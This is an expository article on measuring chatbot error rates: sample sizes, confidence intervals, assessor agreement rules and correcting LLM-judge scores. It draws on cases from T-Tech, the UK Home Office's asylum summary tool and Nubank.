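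T-Tech tested the new agent against the release limit in a separate review of 722 segments. Assessors agreed on a critical error in five of them, or 0.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.6%, which is far below the 5% limit. T-Tech has not published a critical-error rate for the old bot or for human operators, so customers may have had more or fewer serious errors before. The company could have compared the agent with human operators, since Borovkov and colleagues had used the quality department's form to score both operators and their automated system, and found no significant difference in quality.

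Stoianov and colleagues do not explain why they chose 5%. If each conversation counts as one segment, a rate just under the limit would have meant nearly 900 critical errors in the new agent's conversations over eight days. A rate of 0.7% would have meant about 120. The limit seems loose for a programme that pays customers, even if the agent can only give information.

Customers did not report an improvement. Their average satisfaction score went from 4.45 with the old bot to 4.38 with the new agent, and the share of negative ratings went from 18.8% to 20.4%, but neither change was statistically significant. Only about one customer in ten gave a rating, and a rating may reflect the bonus decision as much as the explanation. Human operators also took over more of the old bot's conversations, which may have helped its score. As in the first GOV.UK test, users' ratings were no substitute for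 expert review, because they did not reflect a large fall in the errors experts found.

### When three assessors do not agree

The 0.7% rate, five of the 722 segments, counts only critical errors on which at least three of five assessors agreed. According to the quality team, about 95% of reviewed items reached such a consensus. If the same share applies to these segments, about 36 had no agreed verdict. If all 36 contained a critical error, the rate would be 41 out of 722, or about 5.7%, and the agent would have failed.

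That is an extreme assumption. At least 32 of the 36 would have to be critical to reach the limit, and many of the disagreements were probably about minor faults, so the evidence candidate's release looks safe. But the rule could have decided the outcome for the imitation candidate, which had 25 critical errors in 800 conversations. A sample of that size would normally include about 40 conversations without a consensus, and 15 critical errors among them would have brought the candidate's critical error rate to 5%.

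The rule applies to each category separately, which can hide an error that four of the five assessors found. For example, two might mark an answer as misinformation and two as missing information, leaving no category with three votes. A segment may even count as agreed when three assessors see no error and two see a critical one, so the 36 unresolved segments may not include every possible error.

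A simple calculation shows which errors a majority rule misses. It assumes that assessors work independently and are all equally likely to mark a particular error in a particular category.

| Chance that one assessor marks it | Chance that at least three of five do | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, an obvious error | 94% | Over 99% |
| 30%, a subtle error | 16% | 83% |
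| 10%, a false alarm | 1% | 41% |

The rule removes nearly all false alarms and keeps nearly all obvious errors, but it discards five out of six subtle ones.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found that reviewers often overlook errors of this kind. They asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts then judged 834 passages. In nearly all of these, the first reviewers had disagreed or a language model had flagged a possible error that the reviewers had not marked. In 70% of the comparisons between a first reviewer and an expert, the expert found an error in a passage that the reviewer had accepted. The reverse happened in less than 3%. Because the experts saw mostly doubtful passages, 70% is not the share of errors that reviewers miss in general, but T-Tech's segments without a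 consensus are also doubtful cases.

T-Tech's assessors have also made the same mistakes as one another. To check the offline judge, at least three of them reviewed each of 1,025 answers, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. A later audit found 40 answers in which no assessor had noticed that required information was missing. In 139 others, assessors had marked an error because their review software had garbled the currency symbols, which were correct in the agent's original answer. Adding assessors would not prevent this kind of mistake, because they would all see the same garbled symbols.

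For that check, T-Tech treated an answer as wrong if any assessor had flagged it, because it wanted the judge to miss as few errors as possible. Of the flagged answers used to develop the judge, 26% to 30% had only one flag, so the release rule would have ignored them. Some of those flags will have been false alarms, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that a majority can also outvote a minority whose reading is sound.

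A lower threshold is one alternative. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested it with 14 language models, rather than trained assessors, as reviewers. When four votes were enough to reject an output, the panel caught 30.9% of the bad ones, compared with 19.2% under a majority rule, and still accepted 95.5% of the good ones. But it still missed most of the bad outputs. For a few dozen segments, it would be simpler to have a senior specialist decide every case in which anyone saw a critical error. Some doubt would remain, because specialists can disagree too. When two medical experts judged the same passage for Cecil and Freedman, they agreed 81% of the time. But T-Tech could then have reported a verdict on the 36 segments. At the least, it could have given the rate under both rules.

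### Five weeks after the launch

After the A/B test, T-Tech put the agent into regular service and monitored it for about five weeks. Over the four full weeks from 21 September to 18 October 2026, the agent closed between 84.4% and 87.8% of conversations without an operator, more than in the test. Response times stayed within the planned limit, and the team recorded no operational incidents. Average weekly satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10, lower than for either system in the A/B test.

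Assessors continued to review conversations. On 19 of the first 25 days, they checked 13,615 consultations and recorded errors in 1,644 (12.07%). This rate includes every kind of consultation error, not just critical ones, so it shouldn't be compared with the 5% limit. The closest earlier figure is the 9.3% from the A/B test.

The rise from 9.3% to 12.07% does not prove that the agent got worse. In the A/B test, both systems received the same mix of customers over the same days. After the launch there was no second group, and customers may have asked harder questions or the assessors may have received a different selection of conversations. The earlier figure is also imprecise. The published percentages suggest that about 400 of the 747 interactions came from the new agent, which would put its true error rate between about 7% and 12.5%, a range that just includes the later rate.

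These figures also don't rule out a decline. Errors rose and satisfaction fell, which could be due to either a change in the traffic or a worse agent. T-Tech could have distinguished between these explanations more easily by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the old bot. If both systems' results had fallen, that would have pointed to the traffic, whereas a fall in only the new agent's results would have pointed to the agent.

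The most useful missing number is the count of critical errors among the 13,615 consultations. The company may well have it, since assessors normally note whether an error is critical. At the pre-launch rate of five errors in 722 segments, there would be about 95. A count that size would give a much more precise estimate of the error rate than the pre-launch sample did, and would directly test whether the agent still meets the limit.

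## How many answers to review

After T-Tech launched its agent, its assessors reviewed 13,615 consultations in less than four weeks. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, checked far less of the output of two AI tools used by its asylum staff. One summarises an applicant's interview for the caseworker who will decide the claim. The other is a chat-style search tool that answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Applicants don't use either tool, but a bad summary could affect the decision on their claim.

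The department's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries between April and July 2026 and found a higher error rate than in the pilot, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister said caseworkers must read all the evidence themselves before deciding a claim.

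### Why the percentage reviewed matters little

The 0.3% is an estimate, because the experts checked 203 summaries but the Home Office has not disclosed how many the tool produced. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) calculates it from the department's workload of about 17,515 cases a month, or roughly 70,000 in four months. But the tool only went live on 27 April, so a total of about 52,500 cases, and a share of 0.4%, may be closer.

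The precision of an error rate depends on how many answers people review, not on what share of the total they make up, unless reviewers read a large part of the total. A review of 0.3% of 100,000 answers covers 300, while 0.3% of 10,000 covers only 30. Suppose reviewers find errors in 10% of each sample. With 300 reviews, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. With 30, it could be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

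The experts reviewed 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. They then took a second look at 56 that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original 203, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9%, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). If the experts picked the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval is 17% to 28% for the first review and 11% to 20% for the second. Both intervals lie above 9%, so 203 reviews were enough to make chance alone an unlikely explanation for the difference from the pilot.

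The definition of a failure is a bigger problem than the sample size. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. After the launch, a summary failed if experts found it useless for getting to know the case or scored it low for consistency. They also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but according to Illingworth, a low score on that point could not fail a summary. The two failure rates therefore measure different things, and reviewing more summaries would not make them comparable.

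### Estimating an error rate

The right sample size depends on what the organisation will do with the result. Suppose a bank would keep its chatbot running if 10% of its answers were wrong, but withdraw it at 15%. An estimate that could be off by five points would be too imprecise for that decision, but one accurate to within two points would probably be good enough.

If a proportion *p* of all answers is wrong and people review *n* of them at random, the rate they find will differ a little from sample to sample. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In about 95% of samples, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Statisticians write this multiplier as *z*. If *d* is the largest margin the team can accept, the number of reviews it needs is

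*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

In words, the team squares *z*, multiplies the result by the share of wrong answers and the share of right ones, and divides by the square of the margin. It has to guess *p* before it starts, perhaps from a pilot. If it has no idea, it can use 50%, which gives the largest sample.

| Expected error rate | Margin | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the worst case) | ±5 points | 385 |
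| 20% | ±5 points | 246 |
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 |
| 10% | ±2 points | 865 |
| 10% | ±1 point | 3,458 |

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) uses the figure of 246 as its example for a system expected to be 80% accurate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews, so before adding reviews, a team should ask whether the extra precision could change its decision.

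The formula works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. T-Tech's assessors found critical errors in five of 722 segments, a rate of 0.69%. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.1% to 1.3%, which is too low at both ends. If they had found no critical errors, the same method would have given an interval from zero to zero, even though 722 reviews can't prove that the agent never makes one.

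The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error worked out from the true rate instead of the measured rate. If *p̂* is the measured rate, the two ends of the interval are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The middle of the interval shifts as if about two wrong answers and two right ones had been added to the sample. For T-Tech, *p̂* is 5/722 and *n* is 722, which puts the middle at 0.95% and the margin at 0.66 points. The interval therefore runs from 0.3% to 1.6%, as Stoianov and colleagues report. After 100 reviews with no errors, the interval would run from 0% to 3.7%.

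Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations. He recommends Wilson's method for pass-or-fail scores in samples of 15 to 100 and warns against bootstrapping at those sizes. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the answers already reviewed and measures how much the error rate varies. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes it as common, but it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. If the original sample contains no errors, the new ones won't either, and the interval again runs from zero to zero.

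### Showing that serious errors are rare

For critical errors, a team usually cares less about the exact rate than about whether it is below a limit. The simplest test is to review a number of answers and find no critical errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random answers contain none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The team wants a sample so large that this would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were at the limit:

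(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If reviewers find no errors, 59 reviews are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, 299 that it is below 1%, and 2,995 that it is below 0.1%. The highest plausible error rate after *n* reviews without an error is about 3/*n*.

Even if T-Tech found no harmful behaviour in the 20 conversations it checked before the live trial, that check could rule out only a rate above about 14%. If the 508 failed attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat were a random sample of future attempts, fewer than 0.6% of future attempts would succeed. But they are not a random sample, because attackers learn from one another and change their methods.

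The calculation also shows that a small test can establish little about very serious errors. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers will almost certainly pass a 299-answer test. If it answers 20,000 questions a week, it will give dangerous advice about twice a week. Reviewing enough samples to rule out errors this rare would cost too much, so the team has to look for them deliberately, by red-teaming and by testing the questions most likely to cause them.

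### A pass rule for release

A rule that allows no critical errors can also fail good systems. Suppose the team considers a critical-error rate of 5% unacceptable and 1% acceptable. If it reviews 59 answers and allows no critical errors, a system with a 1% rate will fail 45% of the time by chance.

Factories have the same problem when they decide whether to ship a batch of goods. Dodge and Romig popularized the method factories use, acceptance sampling, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none would have risked failures in battle. Reviewers also cannot check every answer a chatbot might give, although reading an answer doesn't destroy it.

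*Attribute Sampling Plans* defines the rule by two numbers, how many items to inspect (*n*) and how many faulty ones to allow (*c*). For a chatbot, the team reviews *n* answers and releases the system if it finds at most *c* critical errors. The team can then calculate the risk of releasing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

| Answers reviewed | Errors allowed | Chance of releasing a system with 5% errors | Chance of rejecting a system with 1% errors |
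|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 4% |

All four rules protect customers equally well from a system with a 5% error rate. The extra reviews make the organisation less likely to delay a good system. With 181 reviews, the risk of approving a system with a 5% error rate and the risk of delaying a good one are each about 5% or less.

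Systems with error rates between the two limits may pass or fail. Under the 181-answer rule, a system with 2% critical errors passes 70% of the time, and one with 3% passes 37% of the time. A graph of these chances against the true error rate is called an operating characteristic (OC) curve, which *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends for weighing the two risks against the cost of testing. If 3% would also be unacceptable, the team needs a larger sample or a stricter rule.

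T-Tech compared its measured rate of critical errors with its 5% limit. If a rate just below the limit is enough to pass, a system with 36 critical errors in 722 segments would pass. A system with a true rate of 5% would then pass slightly more than half the time, and one with a true rate of 6% about one time in seven. This made no difference for the agent T-Tech released, but for a borderline system it would be safer to require the whole confidence interval to be below the limit.

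### Comparing two periods

After launch, the team wants to know whether the error rate has risen, which takes more reviews than measuring it once, because both periods' figures are uncertain. The healthcare primer recommends working out in advance how many cases a comparison needs to detect a difference that matters. If *p*₁ is the old error rate, *p*₂ the new one and *p̄* the average of the two, the number of reviews needed in each period is

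*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numerator reflects how much the two measured rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the rise the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five.

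To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the team needs about 435 reviews in each period. A rise from 1% to 2% is also a doubling, but detecting it takes about 2,300 reviews in each period because the gap is only one percentage point. The formula also reproduces the sample size given in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models (2026)*, which is 796 observations in each group to distinguish 50% from 57%.

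T-Tech's consultation errors rose from 9.3% in the A/B test to 12.07% after the launch. Detecting a rise of that size would take about 1,950 reviews in each period, but T-Tech had only about 400 from the A/B test. Even with its 13,615 later reviews, it would have needed roughly 1,000 earlier ones. A team that plans to monitor a chatbot therefore has to collect a large enough sample at the start, because it can't go back later and observe the launch version with the same customers.

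### Topics and conversations

Even when the overall accuracy figure is correct, a chatbot may do poorly on one topic. Suppose reviewers check 100 of its answers about tax and find 90 of them accurate. With a margin of ±6 points, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 84% to 96%. To measure accuracy to within two points on each of ten topics, the team would need 865 reviews per topic, or 8,650 in all.

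If the team compares many topics, some will look bad by chance. With 20 equally accurate topics and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction when a team wants several intervals to be right at once. For 20 topics, it raises each interval's confidence level from 95% to about 99.7%, which widens the margin for 100 answers from ±6 to ±9 points. An alternative that takes less work is to treat the worst topic's result as unconfirmed and review a fresh sample of answers on that topic.

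Answers from the same conversation cause another problem. If a chatbot takes a customer's joint account for an account in one name, all its answers in that conversation may be wrong for the same reason. Reading five such answers gives the reviewers much less information than reading one answer from each of five conversations. The design effect shows how many more reviews this requires:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

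Here *m* is the number of answers reviewed per conversation and *ρ* is how strongly errors in the same conversation are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the answers are all right or all wrong). If reviewers read 100 conversations of five answers each and *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 500 answers then give about as much precision as 227 independent ones. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the margin of error is ±3.9 points instead of ±2.6.

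Stoianov and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated intervals for automation and operator time. They resampled whole customers instead of single conversations, which kept each customer's conversations together. A team measuring an error rate can avoid most of the problem by drawing individual answers at random from the whole log. Reviewers still read the earlier messages to understand the question, but they score only the answer drawn.

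### Reviewing risky topics more often

Most of the answers in a simple random sample will be about routine matters. If 2,000 of a bank's 20,000 weekly answers are about loans, a sample of 400 will include about 40 of them. Even if only 10% of the loan answers are wrong, the margin of error for that topic will be about ±9 percentage points.

The bank can instead divide the answers into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each. Say it reviews 200 loan answers and 200 of the other 18,000, and finds 20 errors in the first group and four in the second. The error rate is 10% for loans, now with a margin of ±4 points, and 2% for everything else. But the overall rate isn't 24 out of 400, or 6%, because loans make up half the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. To estimate the overall rate, the bank multiplies each group's rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results:

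(0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 2.8%

You can also get the same figure by weighting each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes this method, among others. A loan answer had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it represents ten answers, and each of the others had a one-in-90 chance, so it represents 90. The 20 loan errors represent 200 wrong answers and the other four errors represent 360, for a total of 560 out of 20,000, or 2.8%.

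The overall figure becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of ±1.8 points instead of the ±1.6 from 400 answers drawn from all the traffic. That trade-off seems worthwhile if mistakes about loans cost customers money. Strata are less useful for reducing reviewers' work. In Kim's calculations, which combine human reviews with an LLM judge's scores, reviewing some strata more heavily reduced the number of human reviews by at most about 13%.

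### Repeated checks and missed errors

All these calculations assume that the team chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, a team whose chatbot fails a release test will change something and test again. Suppose the changes leave the true critical-error rate at 5%. Under the rule of 59 reviews and no errors, each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 39%. The team can reduce this risk by requiring a larger sample after each failure and by using new questions, so that it doesn't just fix the answers it has already seen.

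Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm in monitoring. If a team tests every week whether errors have risen, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the error rate doesn't change. A control chart, which is a running graph with alarm limits, is better suited to repeated checks.

Larger samples do not help if reviewers overlook errors. Say 6% of answers contain a critical error and reviewers notice 70% of these. They will record a rate of 4.2%, and the chatbot will seem to meet a 5% limit. Reviewing ten times as many answers would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. If *s* is the share of real errors that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of good answers they wrongly mark as errors, the true rate can be estimated as

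(recorded rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With no false alarms, this gives 4.2% / 0.7 = 6%. To measure *s* and *f*, the team can mix answers with known errors and answers known to be right into the reviewers' ordinary work. Missed errors also raise the number of reviews needed to show that errors are rare. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, they must review 74 answers without finding one, instead of 59, to support the claim that the error rate is below 5%.

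For T-Tech, missed errors matter more than the width of the interval. By the simple calculation, its three-of-five rule counts a subtle error only 16% of the time. If all the agent's critical errors were that subtle, the measured 0.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 4%, and the upper end of the interval to about 10%. Critical errors are probably easier to notice than that. T-Tech may already be able to use its assessors' qualifying exam results to estimate how many they miss.

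The second stage of the Home Office's review covered only summaries that had failed the first stage or raised concerns, and it cleared 26 of the 56. It could correct the first reviewers when they wrongly failed or questioned a summary, but it could not find errors they had overlooked in summaries they passed without comment. A second review of a random selection of those summaries would have shown how common such errors were. The reporting inbox for caseworkers could not replace this check. It received seven reports in four months, which Illingworth rightly treats as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries.

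### A weekly plan for a bank

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 20,000 answers a week, and the bank can spare 20 hours of its experts' time to review them. If each review takes four minutes, including a look at the earlier messages and the bank's documents, that allows 300 reviews. The bank classes 3,000 of the answers as high-risk because they deal with loan charges, fraud or missed payments. It could divide the time like this:

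| Sample | Reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from 17,000 routine answers | 120 | 8 h |
| Random, from 3,000 high-risk answers | 80 | 5 h 20 min |
| Second review of answers from the random sample | 30 | 2 h |
| Flagged by customers, filters or an LLM judge | 70 | 4 h 40 min |

In the first week, reviewers find errors in six of the 120 routine answers (5%) and eight of the 80 high-risk ones (10%). Routine answers make up 85% of the traffic, so the estimated error rate is 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 10%, or 5.75%, with a margin of ±3.5 points. That is too imprecise for most decisions. If the next three weeks are similar, the combined margin for all four weeks falls to about ±1.7 points. The bank should base its main figure on four weeks and use the weekly result only to look for sudden, large changes.

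Critical errors need a separate count. If reviewers find none among the 320 high-risk answers they read in four weeks, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of high-risk answers contain a critical error. Even so, up to about 110 of the 12,000 high-risk answers in those weeks could contain one.

Under this plan, the bank would need nearly three weeks of reviews before a change and three after it to detect a rise in the overall error rate from 5% to 10%. It reviews high-risk answers more often than their share of the traffic, so it needs about 550 reviews in each period, about a quarter more than with a simple random sample. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take almost 15 weeks on each side. The bank cannot wait that long to discover a serious fault, so it also needs the flagged sample and regression tests before each change.

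Each week, a second expert scores 30 of the answers without seeing the first expert's verdict. After four weeks, the bank will have 120 pairs of scores, which will show how often its experts disagree. The scores won't show which errors both experts miss, so a few of the answers should contain known errors.

Reviewers should start the 70 flagged reviews with the answers that could do the most harm, such as a wrong date for a loan payment. They look for the cause, have the document or prompt corrected, and add the question to the regression test. The bank must leave flagged answers in the pool it draws the random sample from. If it removed them, the sample would contain too few errors and the chatbot would look better than it is.

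## Nubank: automated judges checked against people, and simulated customers

In that weekly plan, the bank's experts read 1.5% of the chatbot's answers. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, uses LLM judges to score far more conversations than its staff could read, and tests new versions of its support agents with simulated customers before real customers use them. LLM judges make mistakes, so their scores need checking against people's verdicts and often need correcting.

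### From a revised prompt to a live test

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for customers who ask where their new bank card is. The agent can look up the customer's details, track the delivery and order a replacement. Its prompt has separate parts, including general instructions, descriptions of each tool, and step-by-step routines adapted from the procedures for human staff.

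Domain experts revise one part at a time. LLM judges then score the new version on real or simulated conversations. If it does at least as well as the current one, it goes into an A/B test, starting with 1% of traffic. If a judge flags a missed address check, for example, the team finds and corrects the part of the prompt responsible, then runs the judges again. Live results take longer, but they can reveal problems that no judge was set up to check for, such as a rise in requests for human help after a new product launches.

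Gupta and colleagues add that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. That saves time, but it seems risky given the damage that a few generic rules did in Commey's experiment.

Nubank measures satisfaction by asking customers after a conversation whether they would recommend the service, then subtracting the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters. The new agent scored 37 points higher than the older one, and the share of customers who managed without a human rose by 29 points. Four other agents built in the same way raised satisfaction by between 4.5 and 40 points. The largest gain was in debt management, where the agent still scored 23.6 points below human staff.

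Versions of the card agent that the judges failed less often also had more satisfied customers. But the older agent could only search help articles and transfer customers, while later ones could track deliveries and replace cards. Those new abilities would have improved both the judges' scores and customer satisfaction, so the judges may be worse at predicting the effect of a small change in wording. The judges had also screened out the least promising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

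### How Nubank tunes a judge

Each judge answers one yes-or-no question about a conversation, which is probably wiser than asking for a score out of ten. In an earlier test described in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a GPT-4 judge used a ten-point scale but could reliably distinguish only three levels of quality.

Three operations analysts each gave a verdict on every example and explained it in writing, and the majority verdict became the label. A program called GEPA then rewrote the judge's instructions. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the examples, and a stronger one, GPT-5.1, compared the smaller model's mistakes with the analysts' explanations and proposed changes. GEPA kept the most promising instructions and repeated the process about 500 times. It used 70% of the examples, and the team kept the other 30% for a final test.

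| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Accuracy if it always gives the commonest verdict | Accuracy with first instructions | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collection of the delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
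| Complete resolution | 90 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

With its original instructions, which were about 12 lines long, the address judge faulted the agent for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had confirmed the address on file. The tuned instructions are about 80 lines long, and the judge now first checks whether the customer needs a new card, whether the agent is sending a physical one, and whether that card is going to the address on file.

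Gupta and colleagues conclude that a few hundred good labels are enough to build a judge. The address judge had only 90 labels, which left 27 for the final test. It got 24 of those right, while always giving the most common verdict would have got 21. The 95% Wilson interval for the judge's accuracy runs from 72% to 96%, so the improvement could be luck. The published margin of ±0.00 shows only that five runs on the same examples gave the same accuracy.

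### High agreement, low kappa

Nubank's process requires a minimum level of agreement before the team trusts a judge. Gupta and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, and give a value above 0.8 as an example of high agreement, but they name no fixed pass mark. Kappa allows for the fact that two reviewers will often agree by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

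κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose experts and a judge both score 1,000 answers, of which 20 contain an error:

| | Experts find an error | Experts find no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Judge passes the answer | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 947 answers, or 94.7%. But if the judge had flagged 65 answers at random, the two would still have agreed on about 91.8%, mostly because nearly all the answers are good. Kappa is therefore (0.947 − 0.918) / (1 − 0.918), or about 0.36.

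If the same judge graded 1,000 answers, half of them containing an error, and caught and missed errors at the same rates as before, raw agreement would fall to 87.5% but kappa would rise to 0.75, even though the judge had not improved. Kappa depends on how common errors are, so a pass mark of 0.8 would be much harder to reach on a good chatbot's traffic than on a test set where half the answers are bad.

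Sensitivity and specificity are more informative to report, because a drop in how common errors are does not by itself change either rate. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of good answers that it passes, here 931 of 980, or 0.95.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges at Meta on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second has higher raw agreement (89.5% against 84.7%) and a slightly higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but it missed 36 violations to the first's 20. Collot and colleagues prefer the first because its average of sensitivity and specificity is higher (0.81 against 0.75). A bank whose reviewers had little time for false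 alarms might still choose the second, but it would need to know both sensitivity and specificity to decide.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity also determine how well it compares versions of a chatbot. The difference it measures between two versions' error rates is the real difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. Nubank's delivery-data judge is 73% accurate. If it is equally good at recognising failures and successes, *J* is 0.46, and a real improvement of ten points will look like less than five.

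Nubank hasn't published either rate for its judges, or a kappa between the judges and the analysts. Its published kappas compare one model with another. On card reissues, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745 after tuning, and GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, reached 0.95. The new instructions were evidently clearer, since different models gave more consistent verdicts. But the models could be making the same mistakes, and on this check the tuned GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still differed from the analysts' on 18% of the test examples.

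### Correcting the judge's error rate

The share of answers that a judge flags is not the error rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If *t* is the true error rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag 0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) of the answers. Solving for *t* gives the same correction as for human reviewers who overlook errors:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

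If the judge flags 12% of answers, the estimated error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 10,000 answers there would be about 933 errors, of which the judge would catch 747. It would also flag 453 good answers, for a total of 1,200 flags.

The result depends heavily on specificity, because most answers are good. The estimate would be 2.9% if specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, and negative if it were below 0.88. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the flag rate. To measure sensitivity and specificity, experts have to review answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because a sample of only flagged answers contains none of the errors the judge missed.

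Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the experts' labels more directly. Suppose the judge flags 12% of 50,000 answers. Experts score a random 500 of the chatbot's other answers, and the judge scores those too. It flags 12.4% of them, but the experts find errors in only 9.0%. The judge's rate is therefore 3.4 points too high on the sample, and the team subtracts that from its rate on the full traffic:

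12.0% − (12.4% − 9.0%) = 8.6%

A tuned version of PPI gives the judge less weight if it is a poor guide to the experts' verdicts:

experts' rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on all traffic − judge's rate on the sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any *λ* fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased. To compare the methods, assume that the judge flagged 36 of the 45 errors the experts found in the sample, and also flagged 26 good answers. The best *λ* is then about 0.55.

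| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 50,000 answers | 12.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Experts alone, 500 answers | 9.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 8.5% | ±3.0 points |
| PPI | 8.6% | ±2.3 points |
| Tuned PPI | 8.8% | ±1.9 points |

The judge's labels alone give by far the narrowest margin of error, but it is centred on the wrong figure. The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than the experts' labels alone, because dividing by *J* magnifies the uncertainty in the two rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is the more precise of the two corrections in large samples. Tuned PPI does best here, and the team would need about 850 expert labels to match its precision without the judge.

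### When the judge saves expert labels

That saving is limited, however many answers the judge scores. With the judge's help, each expert label can be worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this factor cannot exceed two if the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it is judging. In the paper's experiments, the factor exceeded two only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. A judge for a bank's chatbot might do better than that if checking an answer against the right document is easier than writing it.

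The judge has to meet a higher standard for the correction by sensitivity and specificity to beat expert review with the same number of labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 9% of answers are wrong and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 93%. They tested seven judges on people's choices between two chatbots' replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

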